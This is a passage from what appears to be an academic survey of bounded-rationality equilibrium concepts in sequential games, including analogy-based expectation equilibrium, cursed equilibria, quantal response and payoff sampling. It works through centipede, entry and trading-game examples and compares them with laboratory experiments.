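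The average gives more weight to points that are reached more often, so a player's own choices affect his beliefs. Suppose player 1 goes left or right, and player 2 sees this and answers a or b. Right gives him a payoff of 1 whatever she answers, while left gives him 4 if she answers a and 0 if she answers b. She prefers to answer b after left and a after right, so he should go right. But suppose he puts the two points where she answers in one class. If he always went right, he would see only a, expect 4 from left, and switch. If he always went left, he would see only b and switch to right. In the only ABEE, he goes left three quarters of the time. A quarter of her answers are then a, so he expects an average of 1 from left, the same as from right, although left always gives him 0.

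If play never reaches a class, Jehiel determines its average by letting players make mistakes with vanishingly small probability, as Selten did for perfect equilibrium. Every finite game has an ABEE for any choice of classes, and the proof is much the same as for sequential equilibrium. If each point is its own class, the ABEEs are exactly Selten's perfect equilibria.

### The centipede with one class per opponent

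In the four-move centipede, suppose each player groups the other's two moves into one class. Player 1 always passes, while player 2 passes at move 2 and takes at move 4. Play reaches both of her moves in every game, so in player 1's statistics she takes half the time.

At move 3, player 1 gets 1.60 by taking. He thinks that passing gives him 0.80 or 6.40 with equal probability, or 3.60 on average, so he passes. At move 1, taking gives him 0.40 and he expects 0.5 × 0.20 + 0.5 × 3.60 = 1.90 from passing, so he passes there too. Player 2 correctly expects him always to pass. She passes at move 2 because she prefers 3.20 later to 0.80 now, and takes at move 4 because she prefers 3.20 to 1.60. Every choice is a best reply to the averages, so this is an ABEE. Player 1 ends with 0.80 in every game, although he could get 1.60 by taking at move 3. An ε-equilibrium without randomization needs a tolerance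 of 0.80 to reach move 4, whereas here neither player knowingly gives up anything.

The backward-induction solution is also an ABEE. If player 1 takes at move 1 and player 2 plans to take whenever she can, each expects the other to take, and taking is the best reply. Without randomization, the game cannot end at any other move. If player 1 took at move 3, he would have seen player 2 only pass, at move 2, so he would expect her to pass at move 4 and would want to pass himself. If player 2 took at move 2, player 1 would take at move 1. Player 2 never passes at move 4, because her choice there doesn't depend on any belief. There are also equilibria in which both players randomize, with player 1 taking at move 1 between 85 and 88 percent of the time. Jehiel found the same pattern in longer centipedes, where taking happens very early or very late but not in the middle.

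The outcome depends on which player groups the other's moves. The game can still run to move 4 if only player 1 does so, but it can end at move 3 if only player 2 does. In the second case, player 1 knows that player 2 would take at move 4, so he takes at move 3. Player 2 sees only that he takes at half his moves, so she thinks passing at move 2 is worth 0.5 × 0.40 + 0.5 × 3.20 = 1.80, and she passes and gets 0.40.

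### Applications, and who chooses the classes

Jehiel's survey covers applications including bargaining, auctions, financial bubbles and strategic communication. In several, better-informed players exploit another player's coarse statistics. In one example, an employer watches a worker through a probation period, then either leaves him alone for a much longer period or pays for close control that makes him work. Every worker would rather slack when left alone, so an employer with correct beliefs always chooses control, and no worker has a reason to work during probation.

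Now suppose that the employer knows only how often patient and impatient workers have worked in the past, averaged over both periods. Impatient workers slack during probation, and the employer then puts them under control, so they work most of the time overall. She sees their high average but doesn't realize that they work because of the control. Patient workers work for about half the probation period, which is enough to make her think they are probably impatient. She therefore leaves them alone, and they slack from then on.

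In another application, bidders of different strengths compete in an auction where the highest bidder wins and pays her own bid. If the auction site publishes past bids without saying who made them, a strong bidder thinks she faces an opponent of average strength and bids more than she would against one she knew to be weak. With two bidders, the seller earns more than in an auction where the winner pays the second-highest bid, and the good still goes to the bidder who values it most.

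Jehiel suggests three origins for analogy classes. Players may receive only coarse statistics, as in the auction. They may notice some features of a situation and overlook others. Or they may have all the data but simplify what they try to learn, because averages over large groups are easier to estimate. The program in Spiegler and Waizmann's model does a version of this, grouping situations in whatever way best predicts new data. *Coarse Agents and Intergroup Phenomena* (2026) instead defines each player's classes by which of two social groups the other players belong to.

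An economist who can choose the classes freely can explain a wide range of behaviour, as the different endings of the centipede game illustrate. Jehiel accepts this concern, but replies that when the classes reflect the feedback players really get, they are part of the description of the game, just as information sets are. When the feedback is unknown, he recommends checking which results hold for many different classes, though he adds that little such work exists. His reply is convincing when the classes come from published statistics, which an outsider can inspect, but less so when they exist only in the player's mind.

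*Evolutionarily Stable (Mis)specifications* (2020) argues that coarse thinking can persist because it sustains cooperation, which gives players an advantage. It also finds conditions under which analogy reasoners and rational players coexist with equal success. In the centipede game, two players who group each other's moves can earn an average of 2.00 each if they alternate roles, compared with 0.25 for two players who take immediately.

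### Cursed equilibrium

Erik Eyster and Matthew Rabin developed cursed equilibrium in 2005 to explain the winner's curse. The bidder who wins an auction for an oil field tends to be the one who overestimated its value most, and bidders who overlook this pay too much. Cohen and Li (2022), in *Sequential Cursed Equilibrium*, use a trading game from Eyster and Rabin to illustrate this mistake. The game has three equally likely states, and the two players trade only if both accept.

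| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payoffs from trading | (3,−3) | (1,−1) | (−3,3) |
| Player 1 knows | it is 1 or 2 | it is 1 or 2 | it is 3 |
| Player 2 knows | it is 1 | it is 2 or 3 | it is 2 or 3 |

Player 1 accepts in states 1 and 2 and declines in state 3. Player 2 declines in state 1. When she knows only that the state is 2 or 3, she should infer that player 1 accepts only in state 2. She would lose 1 by trading in that state, so she should decline. If both players reason correctly, they never trade.

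A fully cursed player 2 knows that player 1 accepts half the time, but treats this as unrelated to the state. She expects a trade to bring her −1 or 3 with equal probability, an average of 1, so she values accepting at 0.5 × 1 = 0.50. She accepts, trades in state 2 and loses 1. In Eyster and Rabin's general model, a player believes that the others follow their average behaviour with weight χ, between 0 and 1, and their true behaviour, which depends on what they know, with weight 1 − χ. With χ = 0 this is ordinary Nash equilibrium. In this example, player 2 values accepting at 0.5χ − 0.5(1 − χ), which is positive if χ is above 1/2.

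A fully cursed equilibrium is an ABEE in which each player's classes correspond to her own private information. *Cursed Rationalizability* (2026) proves that it is also a Nash equilibrium of a game in which each player's payoffs are replaced by their averages given what she knows, so player 2 values the trade at 1. *Berk-Nash Equilibrium* (2014) derives both concepts from learning with a wrong model. A player considers only theories in which the others' actions are unrelated to the state within each class, and she adopts the one that best fits her data.

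Partial cursedness is harder to justify. Jehiel points out that a player who could work out the weighted mixture would have to know the others' true behaviour, and could then reply to it directly. Cohen and Li treat cursedness as a simplifying habit and do not claim that players really believe the others ignore their information. *Cursed Rationalizability* likewise describes cursedness as an error of inference. As evidence against literal false beliefs, it cites an experiment in which subjects bid against computer players that copied the subjects' own past bids.

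### Two versions for games played in turns

Eyster and Rabin defined cursed equilibrium for games in which everyone moves at once. Suppose player 1 in the trading game decides first, and player 2 sees that he has accepted before she decides. The table of whole plans is the same as before, so cursed equilibrium still predicts a trade in state 2. Eyster and Rabin doubted this, because people probably draw better inferences from actions they have seen.

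Fong, Lin and Palfrey (2023), in *Cursed Sequential Equilibrium*, have players make the cursed mistake at every stage of the game. When a player sees someone act, her new belief about that person's private information is

χ × (old belief) + (1 − χ) × (belief from Bayes' rule).

At every point she replies optimally to these beliefs and to the similarly blurred behaviour that she expects from then on. In the trading game, after seeing player 1 accept, player 2 gives state 3 a probability of χ/2. Her expected payoff from trading then seems to be 2χ − 1, so she accepts if χ is above 1/2, as she does when both players decide at once. Repetition, however, can affect beliefs. If an announcer who always tells the truth says twice that conditions are good, a partially cursed listener believes it more strongly the second time, although the repetition contains no new information.

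In Cohen and Li's sequential cursed equilibrium, players learn correctly from events they have observed but reason badly about other events. Cohen and Li merge each player's information sets into "coarse sets", which are as large as possible provided that the merged points offer the same moves and the player never forgets what she knew or did. She expects each opponent to choose moves with the same frequencies throughout a coarse set, and she takes these frequencies from games that reach her current information set, whereas ABEE averages over all games. In the trading game, a player 2 who has seen player 1 accept looks only at games in which he accepted, finds that the state was always 2, and declines. If both players decide at once, she still trades.

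This concept has a partial-cursedness parameter φ, which plays the same role as χ. Both versions have an equilibrium in every finite game of the kind they cover, and both reduce to sequential equilibrium when the parameter is zero.

In the beer–quiche game, where player 1 is weak with probability 0.1, both types choose the same breakfast in every sequential equilibrium without randomization. Either kind of cursedness, if strong enough, makes the types choose different breakfasts, but which player makes the mistake depends on the kind.

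In cursed sequential equilibrium, player 2 makes the mistake. Whatever player 1 has for breakfast, the highest probability she can give to his being weak is 0.1χ + (1 − χ) = 1 − 0.9χ. When χ is above 5/9, this is below 1/2, so she never fights. The strong type has beer, the weak type has quiche, and both types get a payoff of 3.

In sequential cursed equilibrium, player 1 makes the mistake. All of player 2's decision points form one coarse set, so player 1 thinks that with probability φ she would react to the other breakfast as she does to the one he has. The weak type has quiche, and player 2 correctly infers that he is weak and fights him, so he gets 1. If he had beer, she would not fight, and he would get 2. But he thinks that beer would give him only 2(1 − φ), so he stays with quiche when φ is above 1/2.

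The two versions can also predict opposite choices. *A Comparison of Cursed Sequential Equilibrium and Sequential Cursed Equilibrium*, Fong, Lin and Palfrey (2023), includes a game in which a sender of either type gets the following payoffs:

| | Receiver answers L | Receiver answers R |
|---|---|---|
| Sender sends A | 2 | −1 |
| Sender sends B | 4 | 1 |

The receiver always answers B with R. She answers A with L if she gives the rare type a probability below 1/3, and with R if she gives it a probability above 1/3. The common type has a prior probability of 3/4. In one sequential equilibrium, both types send A and she answers L. In another, both send B because she would answer A with R.

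If χ is above 8/9, only the equilibrium with A remains in the version of Fong and colleagues, because the receiver never moves far enough from her prior belief to answer A with R. If φ is above 1/3, only equilibria with B remain in Cohen and Li's version, because the sender expects R whatever he sends, and B then gives him 1 instead of −1.

These last results depend on the names of the moves. If the receiver's answers to B have different names from her answers to A, the two situations can no longer share a coarse set, and only the two sequential equilibria remain for every φ. Fong and colleagues suggest requiring players to understand that others can respond to public moves, which removes this dependence. Cohen and Li propose a variant that also removes it.

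Without private information, the cursed sequential equilibria are exactly the sequential equilibria. Sequential cursed equilibrium can differ even when players see every move. Suppose player 1 chooses up or down, and player 2 then does the same. Both get 2 if both choose up, 1 if both choose down, and 0 if they differ. Player 2 always wants to match, so player 1 should choose up. But if φ is at least 1/2, he may choose down, because he thinks she would probably choose down even if he chose up. In the centipede game, however, players can't merge player 2's two moves, because she would then forget that she had already passed. Both cursed versions therefore predict taking at move 1.

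### Beliefs that play never tests

Fudenberg and Levine's self-confirming equilibrium keeps exact best replies but requires beliefs to be correct only about moves on the path of play. In the entry game this adds no new outcome, because (Out, Fight) is already a Nash equilibrium. With more players, wrong beliefs can lead to outcomes that no Nash equilibrium allows. Suppose players 1 and 2 decide in turn whether to stop. If neither stops, each gets 1. If either stops, player 3 learns only that someone has stopped, and gives a prize of 3 to player 1 or player 2 and nothing to the other. Player 3 does not care who gets it. A player gains by stopping if they expect to win the prize with probability above 1/3. If both have correct beliefs, their chances of winning add up to 1, so at least one of them wants to stop. But if each thinks the prize would go to the other, neither stops, and they never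 see player 3 choose.

A stricter version of the concept also requires a player to have correct beliefs about play at points that another player could reach by deviating alone. Both players would then have to know what player 3 would do, because either could stop, and with that knowledge one of them would stop.

The centipede ends at move 1 in every self-confirming equilibrium. At the last move that play ever reaches, the player takes for certain. If that move came after move 1, the player who passed just before would know this and would do better to take. ABEE allows passing up to move 4 because player 1 can be wrong about moves that he sees in every game, as long as his beliefs about the averages are correct.

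ABEE and self-confirming equilibrium are more alike when players see less than the full path of play. In a more general definition of self-confirming equilibrium, each player gets some signal about past games, and her beliefs must fit the distribution of those signals. Jehiel shows that, in simultaneous games with private information, an ABEE is a self-confirming equilibrium in which the signal reveals only the opponent's action and the analogy class. Every Nash equilibrium is also self-confirming, because correct beliefs fit any signal. But a Nash equilibrium need not be an ABEE, because a player who knows only averages cannot work out the correct beliefs.

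### Points that play does not reach

The concepts in this section depart from sequential equilibrium in different ways.

| Concept | What a player gets right about points that play reaches | What she may believe about points that play does not reach |
|---|---|---|
| Sequential equilibrium | Everyone's behaviour | The others' actual plans, with beliefs about past moves from small mistakes |
| ABEE | Average behaviour in each class | The average for the class, which comes from its reached points if there are any |
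| Cursed sequential equilibrium | How others act on average, given her current beliefs about their information | No type can lose more than a share 1 − χ of its probability in one stage |
| Sequential cursed equilibrium | What past moves reveal, and average future behaviour | With weight φ, that others would react as they do at reached points in the same coarse set |
| Self-confirming equilibrium | Everyone's behaviour | Anything |

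In the entry games, only self-confirming equilibrium allows player 1 to stay out. The other concepts in the table require player 2 to choose well if he enters, and because she has only one information set, player 1 cannot average her behavior there with her behavior elsewhere or confuse the two.

In sequential equilibrium, small mistakes determine what a surprised player believes about the moves that led to her information set, while she knows what the others plan to do next. In ABEE, they instead determine the average behavior expected in a class that play never reaches, and this average can be wrong about every point in the class except the one that mistakes reach most often. Suppose that in the centipede game player 1 takes at move 1, and player 2 would take at move 2 but pass at move 4. If player 1 groups moves 2 and 4 in one class, he expects her to take at both, because mistakes lead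 to move 2 far more often than to move 4.

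## What each concept keeps and loses

Every finite game with perfect recall has a Nash equilibrium and a sequential equilibrium, and sequential equilibrium also rules out empty threats. Each relaxed concept keeps some of these properties and loses others. The table uses the logit form of AQRE, the version of S(K)-equilibrium in which players test whole plans, and the sequential version of cursed equilibrium with cursedness χ. An option is dominated if another gives a higher payoff whatever the opponents do.

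| Concept | Exists in every finite game | Nash equilibria it includes | Result as the relaxation vanishes | Rules out (Out, Fight) | Players use dominated options | What matters about payoffs | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ε-Nash | Yes | All | Nash | No | If the expected loss is within ε | Size, in fixed units | Falls as ε rises |
| Satisficing (top k) | No | All without randomization | Pure Nash | No | If k is 2 or more | Rank | High with many players, low with few options |
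| AQRE | Yes | Rarely any | Sequential | Yes | Always, but less often | Size, in fixed units | Usually a few points for each λ |
| S(K) | Yes | Strict ones | Nash | For certain only if K = 1 | Sometimes | Rank if K = 1, otherwise relative size | Often one or a few points |
| RSE | Only with noisy payoffs | Rarely any | Sequential | With noisy payoffs | Always | Relative size | Depends on n and the noise |
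| ABEE | Yes | Some | Perfect | Yes | No | Relative size | Depends on the classes |
| Cursed sequential | Yes | Some | Sequential | Yes | No | Relative size | Depends on χ |

### Existence, limits and threats

ε-equilibria always exist because every Nash equilibrium is one. AQRE, S(K), ABEE and cursed sequential equilibrium have their own existence proofs. Satisficing players don't randomize, so some games have no satisficing equilibrium when k is small.

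No RSE exists in the entry and centipede games, where the last player's payoffs are certain, but one exists in every finite game if observations are noisy. If each observation has a normal error with standard deviation σ, the estimate of a move's value has a standard deviation of at least σ/√n, however often people play the move. Every move therefore looks best with at least some fixed positive probability, so Brouwer's theorem guarantees an equilibrium, as it does for AQRE.

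In the centipede game, taking at every move is an ε-equilibrium, a satisficing equilibrium, an ABEE and a cursed sequential equilibrium. It is not an AQRE for any finite λ, because logit players sometimes pass. It isn't an S(K)-equilibrium either. Osborne and Rubinstein point out that a pure strategy profile is an S(K)-equilibrium, for any K, if and only if it is a strict Nash equilibrium. Taking at every move fails this test because player 2 gets the same payoff from all her plans when player 1 takes immediately, so she doesn't settle on one.

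Limits of AQRE as λ grows are sequential equilibria, and so are limits of noisy RSE as n grows. At an information set with m moves, the best move's estimate exceeds its true value half the time, and each other move's estimate falls below the best move's true value at least half the time, so the best move looks best with probability at least 1/2^m. When n is large, players therefore see the best move often. If a worse move also kept a positive probability, players would see it often too and learn that it was worse. In the limit, players choose only optimal moves, and their beliefs are consistent because every move has positive probability before the limit.

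In the limit, S(K)-equilibria are Nash equilibria but not necessarily sequential equilibria, because players who test whole plans learn little about parts of the game they rarely reach. Osborne and Rubinstein prove that players can settle on a single option in the limit only if it is the unique best reply to some behaviour of the opponent. Satisficing equilibrium has no gradual limit because k is a whole number.

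Concepts based on the payoff from each move at the point where it occurs generally exclude the empty threat. In an AQRE of the entry game, player 2 fights an entrant at most half the time, so player 1's expected payoff from entering is at least 1 and he enters at least half the time, whatever λ is. Concepts based on the payoffs of whole plans can allow the threat, because planning to fight doesn't lower player 2's payoff when player 1 stays out.

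### Payoffs and precision

Players never choose a dominated option in ABEE or cursed sequential equilibrium, because they best respond to some belief and no belief makes a dominated option best. The other concepts allow dominated choices. A satisficing player with k = 2 may use her second-best option, and AQRE and noisy RSE give every option positive probability. Under S(K), a dominated option may do better by luck in a player's samples, though players never choose it more often than the option that dominates it.

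Multiplying all payoffs by ten changes the predictions of ε-equilibrium and logit AQRE if their parameters stay the same, but doesn't affect those of the other concepts.

S(K) and RSE also depend on payoff differences that the player cannot influence. In one of Osborne and Rubinstein's games, options a and b both give x if the opponent chooses a. If the opponent chooses b, a gives 1 and b gives 0. The value of x cannot affect a best reply, but in S(1)-equilibrium players choose a with probability 0.73 if x is between 0 and 1, and 0.59 if x is above 1 or below 0.

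The cooperation that sampling produces in the prisoner's dilemma has the same source. When mutual cooperation pays 10, mutual defection pays 4, defecting against a cooperator pays 14 and cooperating against a defector pays 0, about 28 percent of players cooperate if they try each action twice. If both payoffs a player can get against a cooperator are reduced by 10, defecting pays 4 and cooperating pays 0 in every trial, so nobody cooperates. Nash equilibrium, ε-equilibrium, satisficing and AQRE treat the two games as the same.

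The precision of these concepts can be compared in a version of matching pennies from Goeree and colleagues. Player 1 chooses Top or Bottom while player 2 chooses Left or Right. Player 1 gets 10 at (Top, Left), 2 at (Bottom, Right) and 1 otherwise. Player 2 gets 1 in those two cases and 2 otherwise. In the Nash equilibrium, player 1 chooses Top half the time and player 2 chooses Right 90 percent of the time.

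If players are always more likely to choose better options, Top must have a probability of at least 1/2 and Right a probability between 1/2 and 0.9, which leaves 20 percent of all possible combinations of the two probabilities. The logit formula narrows these to a curve from random play to the Nash equilibrium, and fixing its parameter λ picks out a point on the curve. Haile and colleagues showed that without restrictions on the errors, quantal response would exclude almost nothing.

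The game has a unique S(1)-equilibrium, in which Top and Right each have probability 0.56. Reducing player 1's prize from 10 to 3 would leave this equilibrium unchanged but lower the Nash probability of Right to 2/3. Satisficing has no equilibrium at k = 1 and allows every strategy profile at k = 2. ABEE and cursed equilibrium coincide with Nash equilibrium because each player has only one decision point and no private information.

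### Different trees for the same game

Different trees can represent the same strategic problem. In 1952, F. B. Thompson defined the four transformations that theorists call inessential. They leave a tree's reduced strategic form unchanged, and Thompson showed that they are enough to turn any tree into any other with the same reduced form.

- **Coalescing of moves.** In one tree, a single point has three branches, at which player 1 stays out, enters small or enters large. In the other, the first point has two branches, Out and In, and the In branch leads to a second point where he chooses small or large. Coalescing merges his two choices into one.
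- **Addition of a superfluous move.** In the entry game, the Out branch ends the game. One can extend it so that player 2 also chooses Fight or Accommodate there, with both choices leading to (1,3), and put this point in the same information set as her real decision. She now chooses without knowing whether player 1 has entered, so the game has become one with simultaneous moves.
- **Interchange of moves.** If two players choose without seeing each other's choice, either one can come first in the tree.
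- **Inflation and deflation.** These change whether a player remembers her own earlier moves, in cases where her plan already tells her what they were. One of the two trees always lacks perfect recall.

De Bruin's *Game Transformations and Game Equivalence* (1999) gives a uniform proof that these four transformations, and two more that Elon Kohlberg and Jean-François Mertens proposed in 1986, preserve the reduced form. A solution concept is invariant if it gives the same answer for all trees with the same reduced form. Kohlberg and Mertens considered invariance a requirement for a good concept.

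Sequential equilibrium fails the test. Suppose player 2 sees only that player 1 has not stayed out, and the payoffs are as follows.

| | Player 2 answers L | Player 2 answers R |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 stays out | (2,2) | (2,2) |
| Player 1 chooses M | (3,1) | (1,0) |
| Player 1 chooses B | (0,0) | (0,1) |

If player 1 chooses among all three options at once, (Out, R) is a sequential equilibrium, because player 2 may believe that anyone who enters by mistake has probably chosen B. If he instead decides whether to enter and then picks M or B, he picks M because it pays him more whatever she does, so she answers L and he enters. Logit AQRE leads to entry in both trees as λ grows. M always pays at least 1 more than B, so player 1 is at least e^λ times as likely to choose M as B, and player 2 answers L.

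### Voorneveld's result

For finite λ, AQRE depends more heavily on the game tree. Voorneveld and Fagraeus Lundström (2005) studied a large family of concepts in which players may optimize imperfectly but choose better responses at least as often as worse ones. They found that only two of the usual transformations remain inessential: interchanging moves, and replacing a chance event at the end of the game with its expected payoffs. The second is not among Thompson's four.

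Neither of these changes a player's options or their expected payoffs, but coalescing changes the options. Suppose staying out, entering small and entering large all give player 1 the same payoff. If his choice probabilities vary continuously with payoffs and favour better options, he must choose each of the three with probability 1/3. If he instead chooses first between Out and In, and then a size if he enters, he stays out with probability 1/2.

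The two-way entry game shows the effect when the payoffs differ. At λ = 1, player 2 accommodates with probability 0.73 in each of these trees.

| Player 1's choices | Stays out | Enters small | Enters large |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three options at once | 0.17 | 0.27 | 0.56 |
| First Out or In, then small or large | 0.28 | 0.23 | 0.49 |
| First large or not, then small or Out | 0.11 | 0.18 | 0.71 |

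In the second tree, player 1 values In at 1.96, the average payoff from his later choice. The payoff of Out is 1, so he enters with probability 0.72. When he chooses among all three options at once, each of the two ways of entering has its own random error, and either error can make entering look better than it is.

Duplicating a move, for example by adding a superfluous choice after it and then coalescing, has a similar effect. If player 2 has two identical ways of passing at move 4 of the long centipede, then at λ = 1.70 she passes there 12 percent of the time instead of 6. This makes passing more attractive at every earlier move, and player 1's probability of taking at move 1 falls from 0.25 to 0.19.

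Osborne and Rubinstein show that duplicating an option also changes the S(1) equilibrium. Suppose each player has option b and one or more copies of another option. A copy pays 1 against any copy and 4 against b, while b pays 3 against a copy and 2 against itself. In the Nash equilibrium, players choose b half the time however many copies there are. In the S(1) equilibrium, they also choose b half the time with one copy, but only 38 percent of the time with two and 16 percent with ten, because they choose b only if every copy pays 1 when they try it.

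Replacing a lottery with its expected payoff can also change the sampling concepts' predictions, though it makes no difference to Voorneveld and Fagraeus Lundström's family. The coin toss between 0 and 3 loses to a sure 1 in half of single trials, but a certain 1.50 would always beat the sure 1.

### Whole plans or single moves

Nash equilibrium and ε-Nash equilibrium compare whole strategies by their expected payoffs, so they give the same outcomes for every tree with the same reduced form. Replacing each player with a separate agent at every information set can add Nash equilibria, as in the long centipede. *A Characterization of Nash Equilibrium in Behavioral Strategies through Local Sequential Rationality* (Cao and Dang, 2025) shows how to check Nash equilibrium one information set at a time without adding equilibria. The test uses an extra strategy profile, along with beliefs that ignore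 the player's own earlier moves.

The other relaxed concepts generally need to know whether players choose plans or moves:

- **Satisficing.** If three options are worth 10, 9 and 8, a player with k = 2 cannot choose the 8. If she makes the same choice in two steps with two options each, k = 2 excludes nothing. If the best option has a duplicate, the 9 falls to third place, and k = 2 excludes that too.
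- **ε-equilibrium with a test after every history.** In the entry game with a superfluous move, player 2 never learns that player 1 has entered. The test that excluded (Out, Fight) therefore has nowhere to apply.
- **AQRE.** In the long centipede at λ = 1.70, player 1 takes at move 1 with probability 0.25 if players choose moves. If they apply the logit formula to complete plans, the probability is 0.14, and if they choose from the reduced plans, it is 0.06. Two of player 1's four complete plans take at move 1, but only one of his three reduced plans does.
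- **S(K) and RSE.** Testing moves instead of plans turns S(K) play in the centipede into backward induction. RSE uses moves by definition.
- **ABEE.** If players choose whole plans at the same time, each has only one decision point and nothing to average. The centipede then ends at move 1, although Jehiel found that coarse classes could carry play to the last move.
- **Cursed equilibrium.** The trading game has a different answer in Cohen and Li's version depending on whether player 2 sees player 1 accept.

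### Experiments on presentation

Schotter, Weigelt and Wilson (1994), in *A Laboratory Investigation of Multiperson Rationality and Presentation Effects*, gave subjects two-person problems both as trees and as tables. All the games had the same equilibrium outcomes, but the presentation significantly affected which strategies subjects chose. The researchers were surprised that the effects were strongest in the simplest games. Subjects were much more likely to use incredible threats, and to fear them, when the problem had one stage instead of several.

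McKelvey and Palfrey showed in 1998 that AQRE predicts some of these differences. In the entry game at λ = 1, for example, player 2 fights an entrant 12 percent of the time, and player 1 stays out 32 percent of the time. If both players choose at once, player 2 plans to fight 22 percent of the time, because the plan lowers her payoff only if player 1 enters. Player 1 then stays out 36 percent of the time.

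The difference can be much larger. Suppose player 1's payoff from staying out is 1.50 and λ is 20. In the tree, he almost always enters. The one-stage game has an additional equilibrium in which he stays out more than 99.9 percent of the time and player 2 plans to fight about half the time. Sequential equilibrium also permits the threat to fight in the one-stage game, but it does not predict how often players would make it.

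In *Strategy Method Effects in Centipede Games*, Hu, Lin and colleagues (2025) had 192 subjects play six centipede games of six moves each. Every subject played each game in three ways: move by move, by deciding in advance what to do at each of their three moves, and by choosing one of four reduced plans. Every refinement of Nash equilibrium predicts taking at move 1 in all three versions.

Games with reduced plans lasted longer, ending at move 4.00 on average, compared with 3.86 for each of the other two methods. These averages count a game in which nobody took as ending at move 7. Both differences were statistically significant but only a seventh of a move. Subjects always played move by move last because it reveals how each game ends, so practice may have affected the comparison.

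Hu and colleagues had predicted the direction from a theory in which each player thinks the others are less sophisticated than she is, and the least sophisticated choose at random. A player who tosses a coin at each move takes at her first chance half the time, while one who picks one of four reduced plans at random does so a quarter of the time. More sophisticated players respond by waiting longer too. The theory predicts no difference between playing move by move and specifying a choice for every decision, and there was none in five of the six games.

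The theory predicted the size of the effects less well. Hu and colleagues chose three games where it predicted large effects and three where it predicted small ones. Compared with playing move by move, reduced plans delayed the end of the game by 0.12 moves in the first group and 0.17 in the second. The theory explained this pattern better with logit errors added.

Results from other games vary. Hu and colleagues cite a survey by Jordi Brandts and Gary Charness of 29 comparisons between playing a game directly and choosing a strategy in advance. Sixteen found no difference, four found a difference, and nine had mixed results.

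### Is failing invariance a defect?

The argument for invariance is that a rational player who understands a game should not care how it is drawn. According to *Reduced Normal Forms Are Not Extensive Forms*, finding a proper equilibrium of the reduced form is enough to satisfy this requirement without giving up backward induction. In a proper equilibrium, a refinement by Roger Myerson, players make more harmful mistakes much less often than less harmful ones.

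The same work objects that strategic equivalence depends on payoffs, and therefore on the players' preferences. In the entry game, the superfluous move is harmless only if player 2 does not care whether she has planned to fight someone who never enters. If she dislikes making threats, the two game trees describe different problems. In *Transformations of Games*, Perea considers invariance desirable only for someone who believes the transformation does not change the game's strategic features.

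*Invariance of equilibrium to the strategy method I* argues that playing a game directly and choosing strategies in advance are strategically equivalent when the payoffs differ only in scale and starting point. This condition may fail, and a difference in behaviour could then come from a difference in payoffs instead of a failure of invariance. In the centipede experiment, however, the same people played for the same money, and the reduced plans differed from the full ones only by leaving out decisions that could not affect the outcome.

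Sensitivity to presentation is an advantage in a concept meant to describe imperfect players if it matches how people respond. AQRE's prediction about empty threats matches their behavior, at least in direction. The prediction that a second, identical way of passing would nearly double a player's mistakes is much less plausible, since anyone who notices that the two are the same can treat them as one. Logit errors also predict a clear gap between choosing moves and choosing complete plans in the long centipede, but Hu and colleagues' subjects mostly behaved alike under both methods.

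AQRE's dependence on the tree also gives the researcher more freedom. In the two-way entry game, the predicted probability of staying out ranged from 0.11 to 0.28 with λ unchanged, and the payoffs don't determine which tree is right. An experimenter can use the tree that subjects see, but an economist studying a real market often has no record of the tree. For example, a firm might decide whether to enter and how large to be in one meeting or in two, and AQRE would give different predictions for the two cases.

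Logit responses do satisfy a different kind of invariance that Sandomirskiy and colleagues study, in which an unrelated game does not affect how players act in the current one. However, changing the number of steps in a player's own decision can still affect what they choose.

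## How the concepts fare against observed play

Most tests of relaxed concepts in sequential games use the centipede game. Experiments since McKelvey and Palfrey's 1992 study have varied the payoffs, how subjects choose and the number of rounds, which helps to distinguish concepts that the 1992 data cannot separate.

### Centipede games after 1992

Altruism cannot explain passing in *An experimental study of constant-sum centipede games*, because a pass moves a quarter of the smaller pot into the larger without increasing the total. The article compares quantal response models with models that start from players who always take, and a quantal response model fits best.

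The constant-sum game is a hard test for concepts in which players respond optimally to simplified beliefs. Both versions of cursed equilibrium predict taking at move 1 in any centipede. ABEE allows long play when the pile doubles, but not in the constant-sum game. Suppose each starting pot is 1 and, in a four-move game, player 2 passes at move 2 and takes at move 4, while player 1 knows only that she takes at half of her moves. At move 3 he can take 1.44 and expects 0.5 × 0.42 + 0.5 × 1.68 = 1.05 from passing, so he takes. If each player groups all of the other's moves together and nobody randomizes, the only ABEE has player 1 taking at move 1.

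Payoff sampling fits observed play better. In the same four-move game, it predicts that players who try each plan once pass at move 1 about 43 percent of the time, because a player who tries passing sometimes meets an opponent who also passes. A fixed tolerance ε also permits passing, but the tolerance needed rises from 0.25 for play to reach move 2 to 0.69 for it to reach move 3.

Cox and James (2015), in *On Replication and Perturbation of the McKelvey and Palfrey Centipede Game Experiment*, repeated the 1992 experiment and then changed it step by step. Each treatment had ten rounds, with anonymous, rotating partners. The treatments in ExCEN's *Replication and Perturbation of the McKelvey and Palfrey Centipede Game Experiment Instructions* include the 1992 payoffs with and without an inflation adjustment, a game that pays nothing to the player who does not take, and a price clock. When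 players knew each other's payoffs, Cox and James found at most a subtle effect from a ten-second timer and a minimal one from showing a clock instead of a tree. This result doesn't favour any of the concepts, since they all treat a clock and a tree with the same moves alike, but it makes it less likely that people pass only because a tree diagram confuses them.

*Representation Effects in the Centipede Game* reports that subjects passed for longer when payoff information was made less accessible, which was done in two ways. One could describe this as a fall in the rationality parameter λ. In the four-move dollar game, lowering λ from 3 to 1 delays the average ending from move 2.0 to move 2.5, counting a game in which nobody takes as ending at move 5. But lowering λ further, to 0.5, shortens the game again.

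### The centipede as a table of plans

Nagel and Tang (1998), in *Experimental Results on the Centipede Game in Normal Form*, had 60 people at the University of Bonn play a twelve-move centipede game in which each player chose one of seven plans in advance: take at one of their six moves, or never take. The pile grew by about 40 percent with every pass, and the player who took got about 80 percent of it. Subjects played 100 rounds, each time against a random member of a group of six, and learned after each round only where the game had ended.

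First movers planned to take at once in 0.5 percent of rounds. Nagel and Tang scored each model by the sum of squared differences between its predicted probabilities and the actual choice, which counts as 1 for the chosen plan and 0 for the others. Scores run from 0 (perfect) to 2 (worst possible). Nash equilibrium scored 1.99 and random choice 0.86. Quantal response over whole plans, with one fitted λ, scored 0.79, which was better than random choice only at the 10 percent significance level.

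Nagel and Tang didn't test payoff sampling, but the S(1)-equilibrium depends only on the order of the payoffs, so one can calculate it from their design. The table gives the percentage of players who plan to take at each of their chances.

| | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th | 6th | Never |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1, observed | 0.5 | 2 | 5 | 26 | 33 | 23 | 11 |
| Player 1, S(1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 20 | 40 | 25 | 15 |
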